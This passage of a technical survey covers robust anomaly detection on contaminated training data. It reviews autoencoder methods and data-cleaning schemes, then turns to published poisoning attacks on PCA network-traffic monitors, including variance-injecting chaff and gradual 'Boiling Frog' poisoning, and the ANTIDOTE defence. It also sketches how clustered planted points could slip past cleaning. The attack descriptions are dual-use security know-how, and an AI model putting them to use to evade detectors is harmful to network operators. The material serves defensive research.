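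Another possible explanation is that some collections require only a comparison with one or two typical examples of the class. If $d=1$, normalisation reduces every code to +1 or −1, so the decoder can produce only two different outputs, and a detector that still works is making that kind of comparison. On such collections, a good AUC is weak evidence that the layer has recovered the inliers' structure.

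Performance fell when $d$ approached $D$. On Caltech 101 with $d=D=1{,}152$, the AUC was 0.619 and the average precision 0.512, where random scores would give about 0.5 and 0.33. With $d=D$ the subspace is the whole latent space, so every code lies in it and the subspace loss can no longer distinguish between them.

### Tests by other groups

Researchers who developed competing detectors have since used RSRAE as a baseline. Across their experiments, RSRAE usually beats a plain autoencoder but often loses to methods that don't rely on reconstruction. These researchers had an interest in their own methods winning, and their settings may not have suited RSRAE.

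*Unsupervised Outlier Detection using Memory and Contrastive Learning* (Huyan, Quan and colleagues, 2021) reported the following AUCs when 10% of the images were outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs. E3Out trains a network to recognise transformations of an image, such as rotations, and flags images for which the network's predictions have low confidence.

| Data | Plain autoencoder | RSRAE | RSRAE+ | E3Out |
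|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.680 | 0.848 | 0.739 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.703 | 0.783 | 0.846 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.558 | 0.566 | 0.555 | 0.847 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.512 | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.813 |

The RSR layer raised the AUC by 0.17 on MNIST but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where RSRAE was only slightly better than guessing. E3Out's results show that the outliers in those photographs were detectable, so the weakness lay in the reconstruction approach. An encoder trained to restore pixels may produce codes that describe colour and background better than they describe the object, and a robust fit to such codes cannot separate one kind of object from another.

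In Huyan and colleagues' tests, RSRAE+ beat RSRAE on Fashion-MNIST by 0.846 to 0.783, although Lai and colleagues had found RSRAE generally better. When Huyan and colleagues doubled the share of outliers to 20%, RSRAE's AUC on MNIST fell from 0.848 to 0.789. RSRAE still beat the plain autoencoder, but the autoencoder's AUC fell less, from 0.680 to 0.640.

Lindenbaum, Aizenbud and Kluger (2021) also used the Swiss roll in *Probabilistic Robust Autoencoders for Outlier Detection*, but made it so narrow that the 1,000 inliers nearly formed a spiral curve. They added 200 Gaussian outliers and varied their spread around the centre.

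| Variance of the outliers | RSRAE | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.261 |
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 0.751 | 0.979 |

When the outliers were packed tightly together, RSRAE was the best of the eleven existing methods compared, while isolation forest ranked most outliers as more normal than the inliers. As the outliers spread out, isolation forest improved and RSRAE got worse. RSRAE's decline would be expected if distant outliers have more influence on an absolute-error fit, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

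Lindenbaum and colleagues also compared the methods on 13 real data sets, including medical measurements, credit card payments and gene activity in blood cells. RSRAE's average AUC was 0.787, against 0.911 for isolation forest, and it beat isolation forest on only two data sets. On a set of 148 lymph node records, RSRAE scored 0.639 and isolation forest 0.9998. Outliers made up less than 10% of every data set, so resistance to heavy contamination gave little advantage. For such data, a method that takes less computation and needs no neural network may be the better choice.

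### The variational version

RSRAE scores the same data it trains on, but many applications need a detector that trains on one data set and then scores new points. *Novelty Detection via Robust Variational Autoencoding* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2020) introduces a successor for that setting, MAW (Mixture Autoencoding with Wasserstein penalty). MAW is a variational autoencoder, so its decoder trains on random draws from each point's distribution of latent codes.

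MAW encodes each point as a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, one meant for inliers, with a default weight of 5/6, and one for outliers. As in RSRAE, a matrix $A$ reduces the dimension of the encoder's output, here from 128 to two, but it acts on the means and covariances of distributions instead of single points. MAW then limits the rank of the inlier covariance to half the latent dimension, so in the two-dimensional latent space the inlier component spreads along a line, while the outlier component can spread in every direction. For numerical reasons, the software adds the identity matrix to both covariances, so the inlier component is only approximately a line.

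The reconstruction loss is again the unsquared distance. A second term pulls the overall distribution of latent codes towards a standard Gaussian. Variational autoencoders usually measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but MAW uses the Wasserstein distance. To judge a new point, MAW draws codes from the inlier component only, decodes them and measures how similar the outputs are to the point.

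#### The guarantee

Lai and colleagues justify the Wasserstein distance with a simplified problem that leaves out the encoder, the decoder and the matrix $A$. Two Gaussians with means $\mu_1$ (inliers) and $\mu_2$ (outliers) approximate a target Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$. All three have the same covariance, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ must stay a fixed distance apart, and the inlier Gaussian has a weight $\eta$ above one half.

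Between two Gaussians with the same covariance, the Wasserstein distance is simply the distance between their means. The problem is therefore to minimise

$$\eta\,\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|+(1-\eta)\,\|\mu_2-\mu_0\| ,$$

and the solution is $\mu_1=\mu_0$, so the inlier component matches the target exactly. The KL divergence depends on the squared distance instead, and gives $\mu_0=\eta\mu_1+(1-\eta)\mu_2$. If $\eta=5/6$ and the means must be 6 units apart, the Wasserstein solution puts the inlier mean on the target and the outlier mean 6 units away. The KL solution puts the inlier mean 1 unit off on one side and the outlier mean 5 units off on the other. This is the difference between a median and a mean, or between absolute and squared error, in a new setting. The KL divergence is also infinite when the inlier component is exactly flat, so it cannot be used with the low-dimensional inlier model at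 all.

However, the theorem assumes that one component represents the inliers. In MAW, every training point has its own pair of Gaussians, always weighted 5/6 and 1/6. A training outlier therefore also has a dominant "inlier" component, and nothing in the mixture identifies the point as an outlier. When Lai and colleagues varied $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy rose only mildly, even though the inlier component had the smaller weight at the lowest values. This suggests that the mixture does not separate inliers from outliers as the simplified problem assumes.

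#### The results

They tested MAW on network intrusions, chest X-rays, Caltech 101 and Reuters-21578, with 0.1 to 0.5 outliers per inlier in the training data. They again drew the outliers at random from other classes. MAW beat RSRAE and the other competitors on every dataset except Reuters, where a neural method based on an energy function did slightly better and the one-class SVM did about as well. MAW's accuracy fell with each increase in contamination, so it was only partly robust.

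In an ablation on the intrusion and X-ray data, replacing any one of MAW's new features clearly lowered accuracy. One replacement swapped absolute reconstruction error for squared error, which had made no difference in the RSRAE ablation. MAW's latent code had only two dimensions and its decoder worked from random draws, so the network was probably less able to reconstruct every point, which made the choice of loss matter more.

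### An ensemble for text

Pantin and Marsala (2024), in *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text*, adapted the RSR layer to documents represented by a pretrained language model. They made two changes. Their single network, RLAE, adds a term that keeps neighbouring documents close together after the RSR layer:

$$L_{\text{near}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}w_{ij}\,\|Az_i-Az_j\|^2 ,$$

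where $\mathcal N_i$ contains the nearest neighbours of document $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of neighbour $j$. Giving every document the same code would make this term zero, so Pantin and Marsala advise giving it less weight than the reconstruction loss.

The full method, RoSAE, trains 20 such networks. Each network loses a random 20% to 50% of its connections, so the networks differ. RoSAE puts the scores from all the networks on a common scale and takes the median for each document.

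They tested the methods on eight collections in which 10% of the documents were anomalies. These are the AUCs for anomalies from unrelated topics or, in the last four collections, from the opposite class, such as spam among ordinary messages:

| Collection | One-class SVM | RSRAE | RLAE | RoSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.884 | 0.669 | 0.792 | 0.907 |
| Reuters-21578 | 0.851 | 0.768 | 0.829 | 0.926 |
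| Web of Science | 0.876 | 0.731 | 0.843 | 0.939 |
| DBpedia | 0.962 | 0.634 | 0.840 | 0.983 |
| Enron e-mail | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.611 | 0.713 |
| SMS messages | 0.683 | 0.642 | 0.657 | 0.813 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.521 | 0.560 |
| SST2 reviews | 0.575 | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.594 |

The one-class SVM beat RSRAE on six collections and nearly tied with it on the two sets of reviews, where every method performed close to chance. Lai and colleagues found the opposite ranking on text, but they used word features, while Pantin and Marsala used language-model embeddings. These embeddings may already arrange documents by meaning well enough that a simple boundary is sufficient.

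With the neighbour term, RLAE scored higher than RSRAE on six of the eight collections but lower than the one-class SVM on all eight. Only the ensemble beat the SVM on every collection. Averaging out the randomness of training cannot fully explain this, since an older ensemble of randomly pruned autoencoders without an RSR layer scored below a single RSRAE on seven of the eight. The comparison did not include an ensemble of plain RSRAEs, which would show how much the neighbour term adds.

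Anomalies are harder to find when they come from a related topic, such as a story about one metal among stories about another. On 20 Newsgroups, RoSAE's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.718 when the anomalies came from sibling topics, and RSRAE's fell from 0.669 to 0.584. An attacker who wants planted documents to pass as normal would therefore choose related topics.

Neither change deals with outliers that resemble each other. If an attacker inserts many similar documents, they become each other's nearest neighbours, and the neighbour term holds them together just as it does a group of normal documents. All 20 networks also train on the same contaminated collection. Taking the median removes the mistakes of a few networks, but if most of them learn to reconstruct the planted documents, those documents get a low median score.

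## Separating, rejecting or down-weighting suspected outliers during training

RSRAE trains on every data point and relies on its extra layer to limit what the network learns from the outliers. Other defences try to identify the outliers during training, then remove them or give them less weight. If they identify the right points, the network trains on nearly clean data. But they usually have to identify those points using a model that has already learned from them.

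### Wrong entries and wrong points

The idea of splitting data into a clean part and an error part comes from work on linear models. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, start from a data matrix $M$ whose columns are data points. They assume that $M$ is the sum of a low-rank matrix $L$, whose columns share a low-dimensional subspace, and a sparse matrix $S$, most of whose entries are zero. To find the two parts, they solve

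$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad M=L+S .$$

As in Outlier Pursuit, the first term is the sum of the singular values of $L$, and $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. The problem is convex, and $\lambda$ needs no tuning. It equals 1 divided by the square root of the larger dimension of $M$.

Candès and colleagues prove that this recovers both parts exactly, with high probability, even if a constant fraction of all entries are wrong by arbitrary amounts. The wrong entries must fall at random positions, the rank of $L$ must not be too high, and $L$ must not concentrate in a few rows or columns.

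Random positions matter because the wrong entries of a data point can then be inferred from the correct ones. If five sensors always agree and one reading is (3, 3, 3, 9, 3), the 9 is an error and the true value is 3. If all five numbers are wrong, there is no correct entry from which to restore the reading. Candès and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the errors in one column exactly cancel its true values, so no method could recover the column.

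The method also depends on how the data lies relative to the coordinate axes. With the 100 inliers at (±1, 0) and the outlier at (0, 11), keeping the inliers in $L$ adds 10 to the objective, while moving them to $S$ adds $100/\sqrt{101}$, or about 9.95. The method therefore returns $L=0$ and treats every reading as an error. If the data is rotated by 45 degrees, moving the inliers to $S$ adds 14.1, and the method recovers their line exactly. Xu and colleagues point out that rotation does not affect Outlier Pursuit, which penalises the lengths of whole columns instead of single entries.

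### The Robust Deep Autoencoder

In 2017, Zhou and Paffenroth, in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, replaced the low-rank part with an autoencoder. Their Robust Deep Autoencoder splits the data $X$ into a part $L$ that the network can reconstruct and a part $S$ that it cannot. For whole outliers, the problem is

$$\min\ \|L-f(L)\|+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|s_i\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad X=L+S,$$

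where $f$ is the autoencoder and $s_i$ is the part of $S$ that belongs to data point $i$. The second term favours solutions in which most points have $s_i=0$. Another version penalises single entries, which suits scattered errors such as faulty pixels.

Training alternates between the two parts:

1. Start with $S=0$.
2. Subtract $S$ from the data and train the autoencoder for a few epochs on the remainder, $L$.
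3. Replace $L$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and set $S=X-L$.
4. Shrink $S$, and return to step 2 until the split settles.

The two penalties shrink $S$ differently. Suppose a point's part of $S$ is (3, 4) and $\lambda=3.5$. The entrywise version moves each number 3.5 closer to zero, stopping at zero, which leaves (0, 0.5). The whole-point version shortens the vector from length 5 to 1.5, which leaves (0.9, 1.2). This version sets any vector shorter than $\lambda$ to zero, so the method flags a point only if its distance from the reconstruction exceeds $\lambda$.

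A flagged point also stays in training, but in the next round the network trains on a substitute at distance $\lambda$ from the point's last reconstruction, in the direction of the original point. This limits the outlier's influence in any one round. But if the network has enough capacity to fit the substitute, the outlier's part of $S$ shrinks by $\lambda$ in each further round, so the outcome depends on when training stops. If the network fits everything in the first round, $S$ is zero and the method flags nothing.

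Zhou and Paffenroth tested the method on 4,859 handwritten fours mixed with 265 other digits, so 5.2% of the images were outliers. It reached an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for isolation forest. They used the true labels both to choose $\lambda$ and to tune isolation forest. The comparison did not include an ordinary autoencoder, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from splitting the data. They also do not prove that the alternating steps converge to the best split.

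Lindenbaum and colleagues later tested the version for whole outliers on 13 data sets. Its average AUC was 0.829, compared with 0.911 for isolation forest. On their narrow Swiss roll, that version's AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.81, depending on the spread of the outliers.

### Learned inclusion gates

Lindenbaum and colleagues' own method, the probabilistic robust autoencoder, decides whether to include each point in training at all. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the network trains on point $i$ and 0 if it does not. The loss is

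$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}b_i\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}b_i .$$

Each included point adds its squared error to the objective and subtracts $\lambda$. For a given network, including exactly the points whose squared error is below $\lambda$ therefore minimizes the objective.

Searching over all combinations of zeros and ones is impractical, so the method replaces each $b_i$ with a random gate,

$$g_i=\max\{0,\ \min(1,\ \mu_i+\varepsilon_i)\},$$

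where $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $\mu_i$ together with the network's weights. After training, $\mu_i$ is the anomaly score, with a low value marking a likely outlier. New points have no gate, so the detector scores them by reconstruction error.

Lindenbaum and colleagues prove that a version of the random problem has the same solution as the original if the original has a single best solution that is clearly better than the rest. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this solution excludes the outliers. The autoencoder that traces an upside-down V through the 100 inliers and the outlier at (0, 11) reconstructs all 101 points exactly. The loss is then $-101\lambda$ with every point included and $-100\lambda$ without the outlier, so the best solution includes the outlier. That autoencoder's code is one number, the same length that Lindenbaum and colleagues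 used on their real data.

In the 2021 experiments, the two versions of the method averaged AUCs of 0.930 and 0.935 on the 13 real data sets, though isolation forest beat both on three. On the Swiss roll, both versions scored above 0.96 however widely the outliers were spread. The randomness of the gates seems to help. On a collection of yeast proteins, a plain autoencoder scored 0.741, a version with non-random gates 0.773, and the two versions with random gates 0.834 and 0.840.

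Lindenbaum and colleagues also tested the method on a linear problem with 10,000 points in 200 dimensions, 99% of them random outliers. It identified the inliers exactly in seven of ten runs. They state that the method relies on outliers being diverse, so random outliers are the favourable case.

If $\lambda$ is too small, the method may discard too many inliers early in training and lose the ability to tell inliers from outliers. They suggest keeping $\lambda$ below the average squared length of the data points, which is roughly the error of an outlier that the network cannot reconstruct at all. They used $\lambda=1$ for all the real data sets and left a rigorous rule for choosing it to future work.

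### Rejection by latent code

An outlier that the network reconstructs well may still have an unusual latent code. Beggel and colleagues use this in their 2019 method, built on an adversarial autoencoder. In this kind of autoencoder, a second network learns to distinguish latent codes from random draws from a chosen distribution, here a two-dimensional Gaussian, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Normal images should then have codes near the centre of the Gaussian, and anomalies in its sparse outer parts.

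Training has three phases:

1. The network trains on all images for 500 epochs.
2. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the latent codes, leaving out about 2% of them. Those images get a weight of zero, and the network trains on the rest for 100 epochs. The method repeats this phase ten times.
3. The network trains again, with negative weights for the rejected images that it reconstructs worst. This pushes their errors up.

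Ten rounds at 2% can reject up to about 18% of the data. Beggel and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rejected images are normal, so they give negative weights only to the 20% of rejected images with the highest errors.

The finished detector flags an image if its reconstruction error is high or its latent code is improbable. These are the balanced accuracies for anomalies of the kind that contaminated the training data:

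| Normal class and anomaly | Anomalies in training | Plain autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0, digit 2 | 1% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Digit 0, digit 2 | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| T-shirts, pullovers | 1% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| T-shirts, pullovers | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

On the digits, most of the improvement came from the adversarial autoencoder and its second score. Rejection helped more with pullovers, which are harder to distinguish from T-shirts. But at 0.1% contamination, the training set contained only about six pullovers, and removing them is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.09. Part of that gain probably came from the negative weights or the additional training.

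Beggel and colleagues also identify a weakness in using latent codes. Anomalies that form a small local cluster may have more probable codes than normal images near the edge of the distribution.

### How much to reject

Choosing how many points to reject is a trade-off between removing outliers and keeping useful normal data. In *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) got the best results in their tests by rejecting 5 to 10 percentage points more of the data than was actually contaminated. With handwritten sixes as the normal class, rejecting the top 10% of scores gave an AUC of 0.928, while rejecting the top 20% gave 0.936.

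They explain this by the overlap between the scores of normal and abnormal points. Let $p_n$ and $p_a$ be the densities of the two groups' scores. They look for the threshold $\tau$ that keeps as much as possible of the normal points' total error and as little as possible of the anomalies', each as a share of the group's own total. At the best threshold,

$$\frac{p_n(\tau)}{p_a(\tau)}=\frac{\text{mean normal score}}{\text{mean abnormal score}} .$$

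As the two groups become more alike, the right side rises towards 1. The threshold then has to move down into the normal scores, and the method rejects more points.

The analyst can't use this formula directly without labels, so the method estimates thresholds from the scores in each batch of training data. The upper threshold is

$$\tau_N=\text{median}+\frac{3.5}{0.6745}\,\text{MAD},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. For the first 15 epochs, the network ignores every point above $\tau_N$. After that, the method also fits two Gaussian distributions to the scores, one for normal points and one for anomalies. A lower threshold lies where the two curves cross or 2.5 standard deviations above the normal mean, whichever is higher. Points between the lower and upper thresholds get a weight of 0.1, and points below both keep full weight.

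Lee and colleagues report these AUCs for a plain autoencoder on images:

| Data | Contamination | No rejection | Fixed 20% rejection | Adaptive rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0.933 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| MNIST | 20% | 0.813 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.887 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 0.788 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Adaptive rejection does about as well as rejecting a fixed 20% when the data is contaminated, and it does less harm when the data is clean. But it recovers only about a third of the AUC lost to contamination on MNIST, and about half on Fashion-MNIST. Using a robust loss alone did not help on MNIST with 10% contamination. An autoencoder trained with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error for large errors, had an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.866 for one trained with squared error.

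On 30 tabular data sets with 20% contamination, adaptive rejection raised the autoencoder's average AUC from 0.562 to 0.655. But it failed completely on some of them, giving most anomalies lower scores than most normal points. The AUC was 0.131 on a set of wine measurements, 0.136 on one of handwritten digits and 0.146 on musk, a set of chemical compounds.

The contamination in these tests consisted of noisy copies of the test anomalies, so the network probably learned to reconstruct the kind of anomaly it was supposed to flag. Lindenbaum and colleagues' result on the musk data supports this: a plain autoencoder had an AUC of 0.956 when only 3.1% of the points were anomalies. However, the two groups used different networks, and Lee and colleagues do not give a clean-data result for each table.

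### Bopeto: watching the first ten rounds

Bopeto, the cleaning method presented in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tracks how a point's reconstruction changes from one round to the next, whereas the methods above assess a point by its error or latent code at some stage of training. It cleans the data before the main training begins, so the analyst can use any detector afterwards.

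Bopeto works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on the contaminated data with squared error, for only ten rounds.
2. After each round $t$, compute the cosine similarity $s_i^{(t)}$ between each point and its reconstruction. This is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.
3. Compute the changes $\delta_i^{(t)}=s_i^{(t)}-s_i^{(t-1)}$ and their standard deviation,

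$$\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\delta_i^{(t)}-\bar\delta_i\big)^2},$$

where $T=10$ and $\bar\delta_i$ is the average change for that point.

4. Run an isolation forest on the values $\sigma_i$ and delete the points it flags.

Suppose one point's similarity over four rounds is 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and another's is 0.50, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80. Both end at 0.80, so their final similarities cannot separate them, but the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their changes between rounds can. The first point changes by 0.10 each time, so $\sigma=0$, while the second changes by 0.30, −0.20 and 0.20, so $\sigma$ is about 0.22.

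The autoencoder's weights change quickly in the first rounds, and the method assumes that reconstructions of anomalies then fluctuate differently from those of normal points. Longer training would hide the difference, because all reconstructions eventually settle. The paper supports this assumption with experiments but not a proof. The isolation forest flags values in sparse regions, which can include points whose reconstructions are unusually steady.

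#### What the cleaning achieved

The experiments covered ten data sets, including network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images. The training data contained 60% of the normal points, and the researchers added anomalies to it in nine steps. In the heart data, contamination rose from 7.2% to 41.2%. The researchers trained eight detectors on the data before and after cleaning.

Cleaning the training data with Bopeto raised F1 by 11.2% on average and accuracy by 7.3%. Bopeto kept at least 90% of the normal points and in the best cases removed all the contamination. It also improved results more than an earlier method that weights points by their reconstruction errors, and using the two together worked better than the earlier method alone. Cleaning took about ten minutes per data set on a laptop-class processor.

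Cleaning helped some detectors much more than others. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, improved from an average F1 of 0.23 to 0.50 over the ten data sets. The plain autoencoder improved only from 0.72 to 0.74, and on five of the data sets its average F1 did not change. The average gain of 11.2% is therefore a poor guide to how much cleaning helps a detector based on reconstruction error.

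#### Where it fails

Bopeto performs poorly once contamination exceeds about 23%, because the anomalies' $\sigma_i$ values are then no longer rare. On one network traffic dataset, normal and anomalous samples were hard to separate because their $\sigma_i$ values overlapped.

The isolation forest always flags some points as unusual, even in data that contains no anomalies. Most of the normal points it wrongly removes lie in sparse regions or at their edges. The paper suggests that some of these points may be faulty and recommends that people inspect them. But they may also be valid examples of a rare event, and a detector trained without them will raise false alarms whenever that event occurs.

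A data-cleaning method that keeps 90% of the normal points can still remove an entire type of normal behavior. If 4% of normal readings come from an annual maintenance run, the method can delete all of them and still keep 96% of the normal data.

### Guessing the share of outliers

Most of these methods need a setting that depends on how many outliers there are or how badly the network reconstructs them.

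| Method | Evidence against a point | What the analyst must set |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Deep Autoencoder | distance from its reconstruction | $\lambda$, chosen with labels in the main test |
| Probabilistic robust autoencoder | squared error | $\lambda$, from a rule of thumb |
| Latent rejection | position of its latent code | share to reject per round, number of rounds |
| Adaptive rejection | score compared with the rest of the batch | cut-offs of 3.5 and 2.5, weight of 0.1 |
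| Bopeto | variability over ten rounds | nothing directly, but the isolation forest needs a cut-off |

Even simple trimming requires an assumption about the share of outliers in the data. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) describes finding the centre of a group of crop records by repeatedly discarding the farthest points and averaging the rest. The share discarded must be at least the largest share of outliers the analyst expects. Latent outlier exposure, a 2022 method that infers which training points are anomalies, also uses the share of outliers. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) says that the method does so to avoid degenerate solutions, and that estimating this share remains a challenge.

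Adaptive methods rely on assumptions about the scores instead of a given share of anomalies. Fitting two Gaussian curves to the scores can estimate that share only if the anomalies form a visible group at the high end. Bopeto doesn't need the share as an input, but it starts to fail when the share reaches 23%, and an analyst who has no idea of the share can't tell whether it is below that limit.

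### When outliers help to choose what stays

A more basic weakness is that each method identifies outliers using a model trained partly on those outliers. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of 57 data sets, contaminated training data hurt every detector of the same type as its own and every reconstruction-based detector. Its method filters the training points with a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights. This gave the best F1 of the 14 methods compared, but the teacher also learns from the outliers, after a delay.

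The following example is a piece of reasoning, since none of these papers tests this arrangement. Suppose a detector fits a plane to 1,030 points in three dimensions, with the centre known to be the origin:

| Group | Number of points | Position | Score after the first PCA fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common normal | 960 | (±1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Rare normal | 40 | (0, ±1, 0) | 1 |
| Planted | 30 | (0, 0, 1.2) | 0 |

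The squared coordinates along the three axes sum to 960, 40 and 43.2, so the PCA plane contains the first and third axes. The planted points lie exactly in this plane, and only the rare normal points have any reconstruction error.

If the analyst knows that there are exactly 30 outliers and deletes the 30 points with the highest scores, all 30 deleted points are rare normal points. The sums are now 960, 10 and 43.2, so the next fit selects the same wrong plane by a wider margin. Deleting the last ten rare points leaves 990 points, all with a score of 0. The cleaning has removed none of the planted points, yet it seems to have worked perfectly because no error remains and 96% of the normal data is still there.

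Learned gates can produce the same result. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best solution fits the correct plane and excludes the 30 planted points. But if the network first settles on the PCA plane, the 40 rare points have a squared error of 1, so their gates close and they stop influencing the fit. Tilting the plane slightly towards them would then only increase the error of the planted points, so training stays on the wrong plane.

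Bopeto may fail in a different way. Nearly identical points have nearly identical reconstructions in every round, so a tight cluster also has nearly identical values of $\sigma_i$. These values can form a dense group, which the isolation forest may miss because it looks for sparse ones. Exact copies would be easy to find and delete, but an attacker could vary them slightly.

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found in simulations with one-dimensional data that masking was worse when the outliers were densely clustered. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for several methods based on repeated trimming or deletion, the share of outliers they can tolerate is inversely proportional to the dimension of the data.

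A better first fit, such as least absolute deviations, would solve the example. It selects the correct plane because the total absolute error is 36 for that plane and 40 for the wrong one. The planted points then score 1.2 and every normal point scores 0, so trimming removes only the 30 planted points. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulated regression with 20 outliers among 200 cases. Ordinary least squares missed several outliers and flagged many clean cases, while a robust fit flagged all 20 outliers and almost no clean cases. No first fit has a comparable guarantee for a nonlinear autoencoder.

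If the attacker plants 45 points instead of 30, even the best first fit is not enough, because the wrong plane now holds 1,005 points and the correct one 1,000. The positions of the points don't show which small group is normal. *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* (2008) likewise notes that a small, tight group of outliers might be contamination or a proper group of its own. To decide, the analyst needs information from outside the data, such as where each record came from, or a person's judgement of the 40 readings that the cleaning step would delete.

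## Poisoning and contamination tests on working detectors

The theorems on adversarial outliers assume an attacker can place points anywhere, while most experiments on neural detectors drew their outliers at random. Real attackers have less freedom than the theorems assume, but they choose their points deliberately. They can usually change only part of the training data, must avoid setting off the alarm, and want one particular later attack to go unnoticed. Researchers have tested such attackers on PCA detectors for network traffic and autoencoder detectors for industrial plants.

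### Poisoning a PCA traffic monitor

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the traffic monitor in 2004. Every five minutes, it records the volume of traffic on every link of a backbone network, which connects an internet provider's hubs with high-capacity links. Normal volumes rise and fall together, so they lie near a low-dimensional subspace. The monitor raises an alarm when the squared distance between the measured volumes and that subspace exceeds a threshold. Because traffic patterns drift, the operator refits the subspace every week.

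*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studpies an attacker who plans a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. In the training week before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will take. The attacker controls one entry point to the network but can't delay or delete other people's traffic or falsify the operator's measurements.

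Chaff adds the same amount to every link on its route, so it stretches the data in the same direction as the later flood. The chaff has to vary over time, because steady chaff would only shift the mean, which PCA subtracts. Sending 10 extra units all the time adds no variance, while sending 20 units half the time adds a variance of 100 with the same total traffic. The result is the same kind of tilt as in the two-dimensional example, where an outlier at (5, 5) hid a later anomaly at (4, 0.94).

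Nelson (2010), a co-author, gives the fullest account of the experiments in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. The data came from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 hubs and 144 routes. The researchers trained the monitor on one week of August 2004 and tested it on the next, simulating a flood on every route in every five-minute interval, or about 290,000 floods in all. They chose these weeks because PCA missed the fewest floods in them.

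Without poisoning, PCA missed 3.67% of the floods. Chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% had the following effects:

- An attacker who saw only the traffic at the entry point, and added more chaff when traffic was already heavy, raised the share of missed floods to 28%.
- An attacker who knew all traffic on the network in advance raised it to 38%. Nobody could have this knowledge in practice, so the figure shows roughly how far such attacks could go.

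Chaff sent at random times had the least effect. With 30% more traffic, the all-knowing attacker evaded detection over 90% of the time, but Nelson warns that so much chaff would probably attract attention. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because when the locally informed attacker added 20% more traffic, the trade-off between detected floods and false alarms was already close to that of random guessing.

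*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the study, reported slightly different figures. Adding 4% more traffic doubled the share of missed floods from 4% to 8%, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Keeping more principal components did not protect the monitor.

Ordinary faults can also distort the fit. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found PCA monitors difficult to tune in practice. Nelson notes that they also observed routing outages contaminating the normal subspace.

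### Spreading the poison over several weeks

An attacker can start with a little chaff and add more each week, which Rubinstein and colleagues called a Boiling Frog attack. The monitor discards the intervals it flagged before each weekly refit, which should remove obvious chaff. But unflagged chaff stays in the training data, so each refitted model accepts a little more.

When the chaff raised traffic by a further 5% each week, PCA missed half of the floods after three weeks. A one-week attack would have needed an 18% increase to do the same. With weekly growth of 15%, PCA missed more than 70% of the floods within three weeks. At the slower growth rates, the monitor discarded only about 5% of the chaff.

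These figures come from simulated traffic without long-term drift. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that PCA often performed poorly even without an attacker. The attack therefore worked in the simulation even though conditions there were better for PCA than on the real network.

### ANTIDOTE

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, changes both the fit and the threshold. For the fit it uses PCA-Grid, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-Grid maximises the MAD (the median distance of the values from their median) instead of the variance. In the earlier example of five length measurements, recording 6.31 as 63.1 raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.4, while the MAD stays at 0.03. PCA-Grid also centres the data at the spatial median. Maximising the MAD has no direct solution like PCA's eigenvectors, so the method tries a grid of angles and refines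 the best one.

The new threshold is necessary because a robust fit leaves the outliers far from the subspace. The original threshold assumes Gaussian errors, and on PCA-Grid's errors it was so low that it would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. It estimates the distribution's centre and width from the median and MAD of the squared errors, so a few huge errors barely move the threshold.

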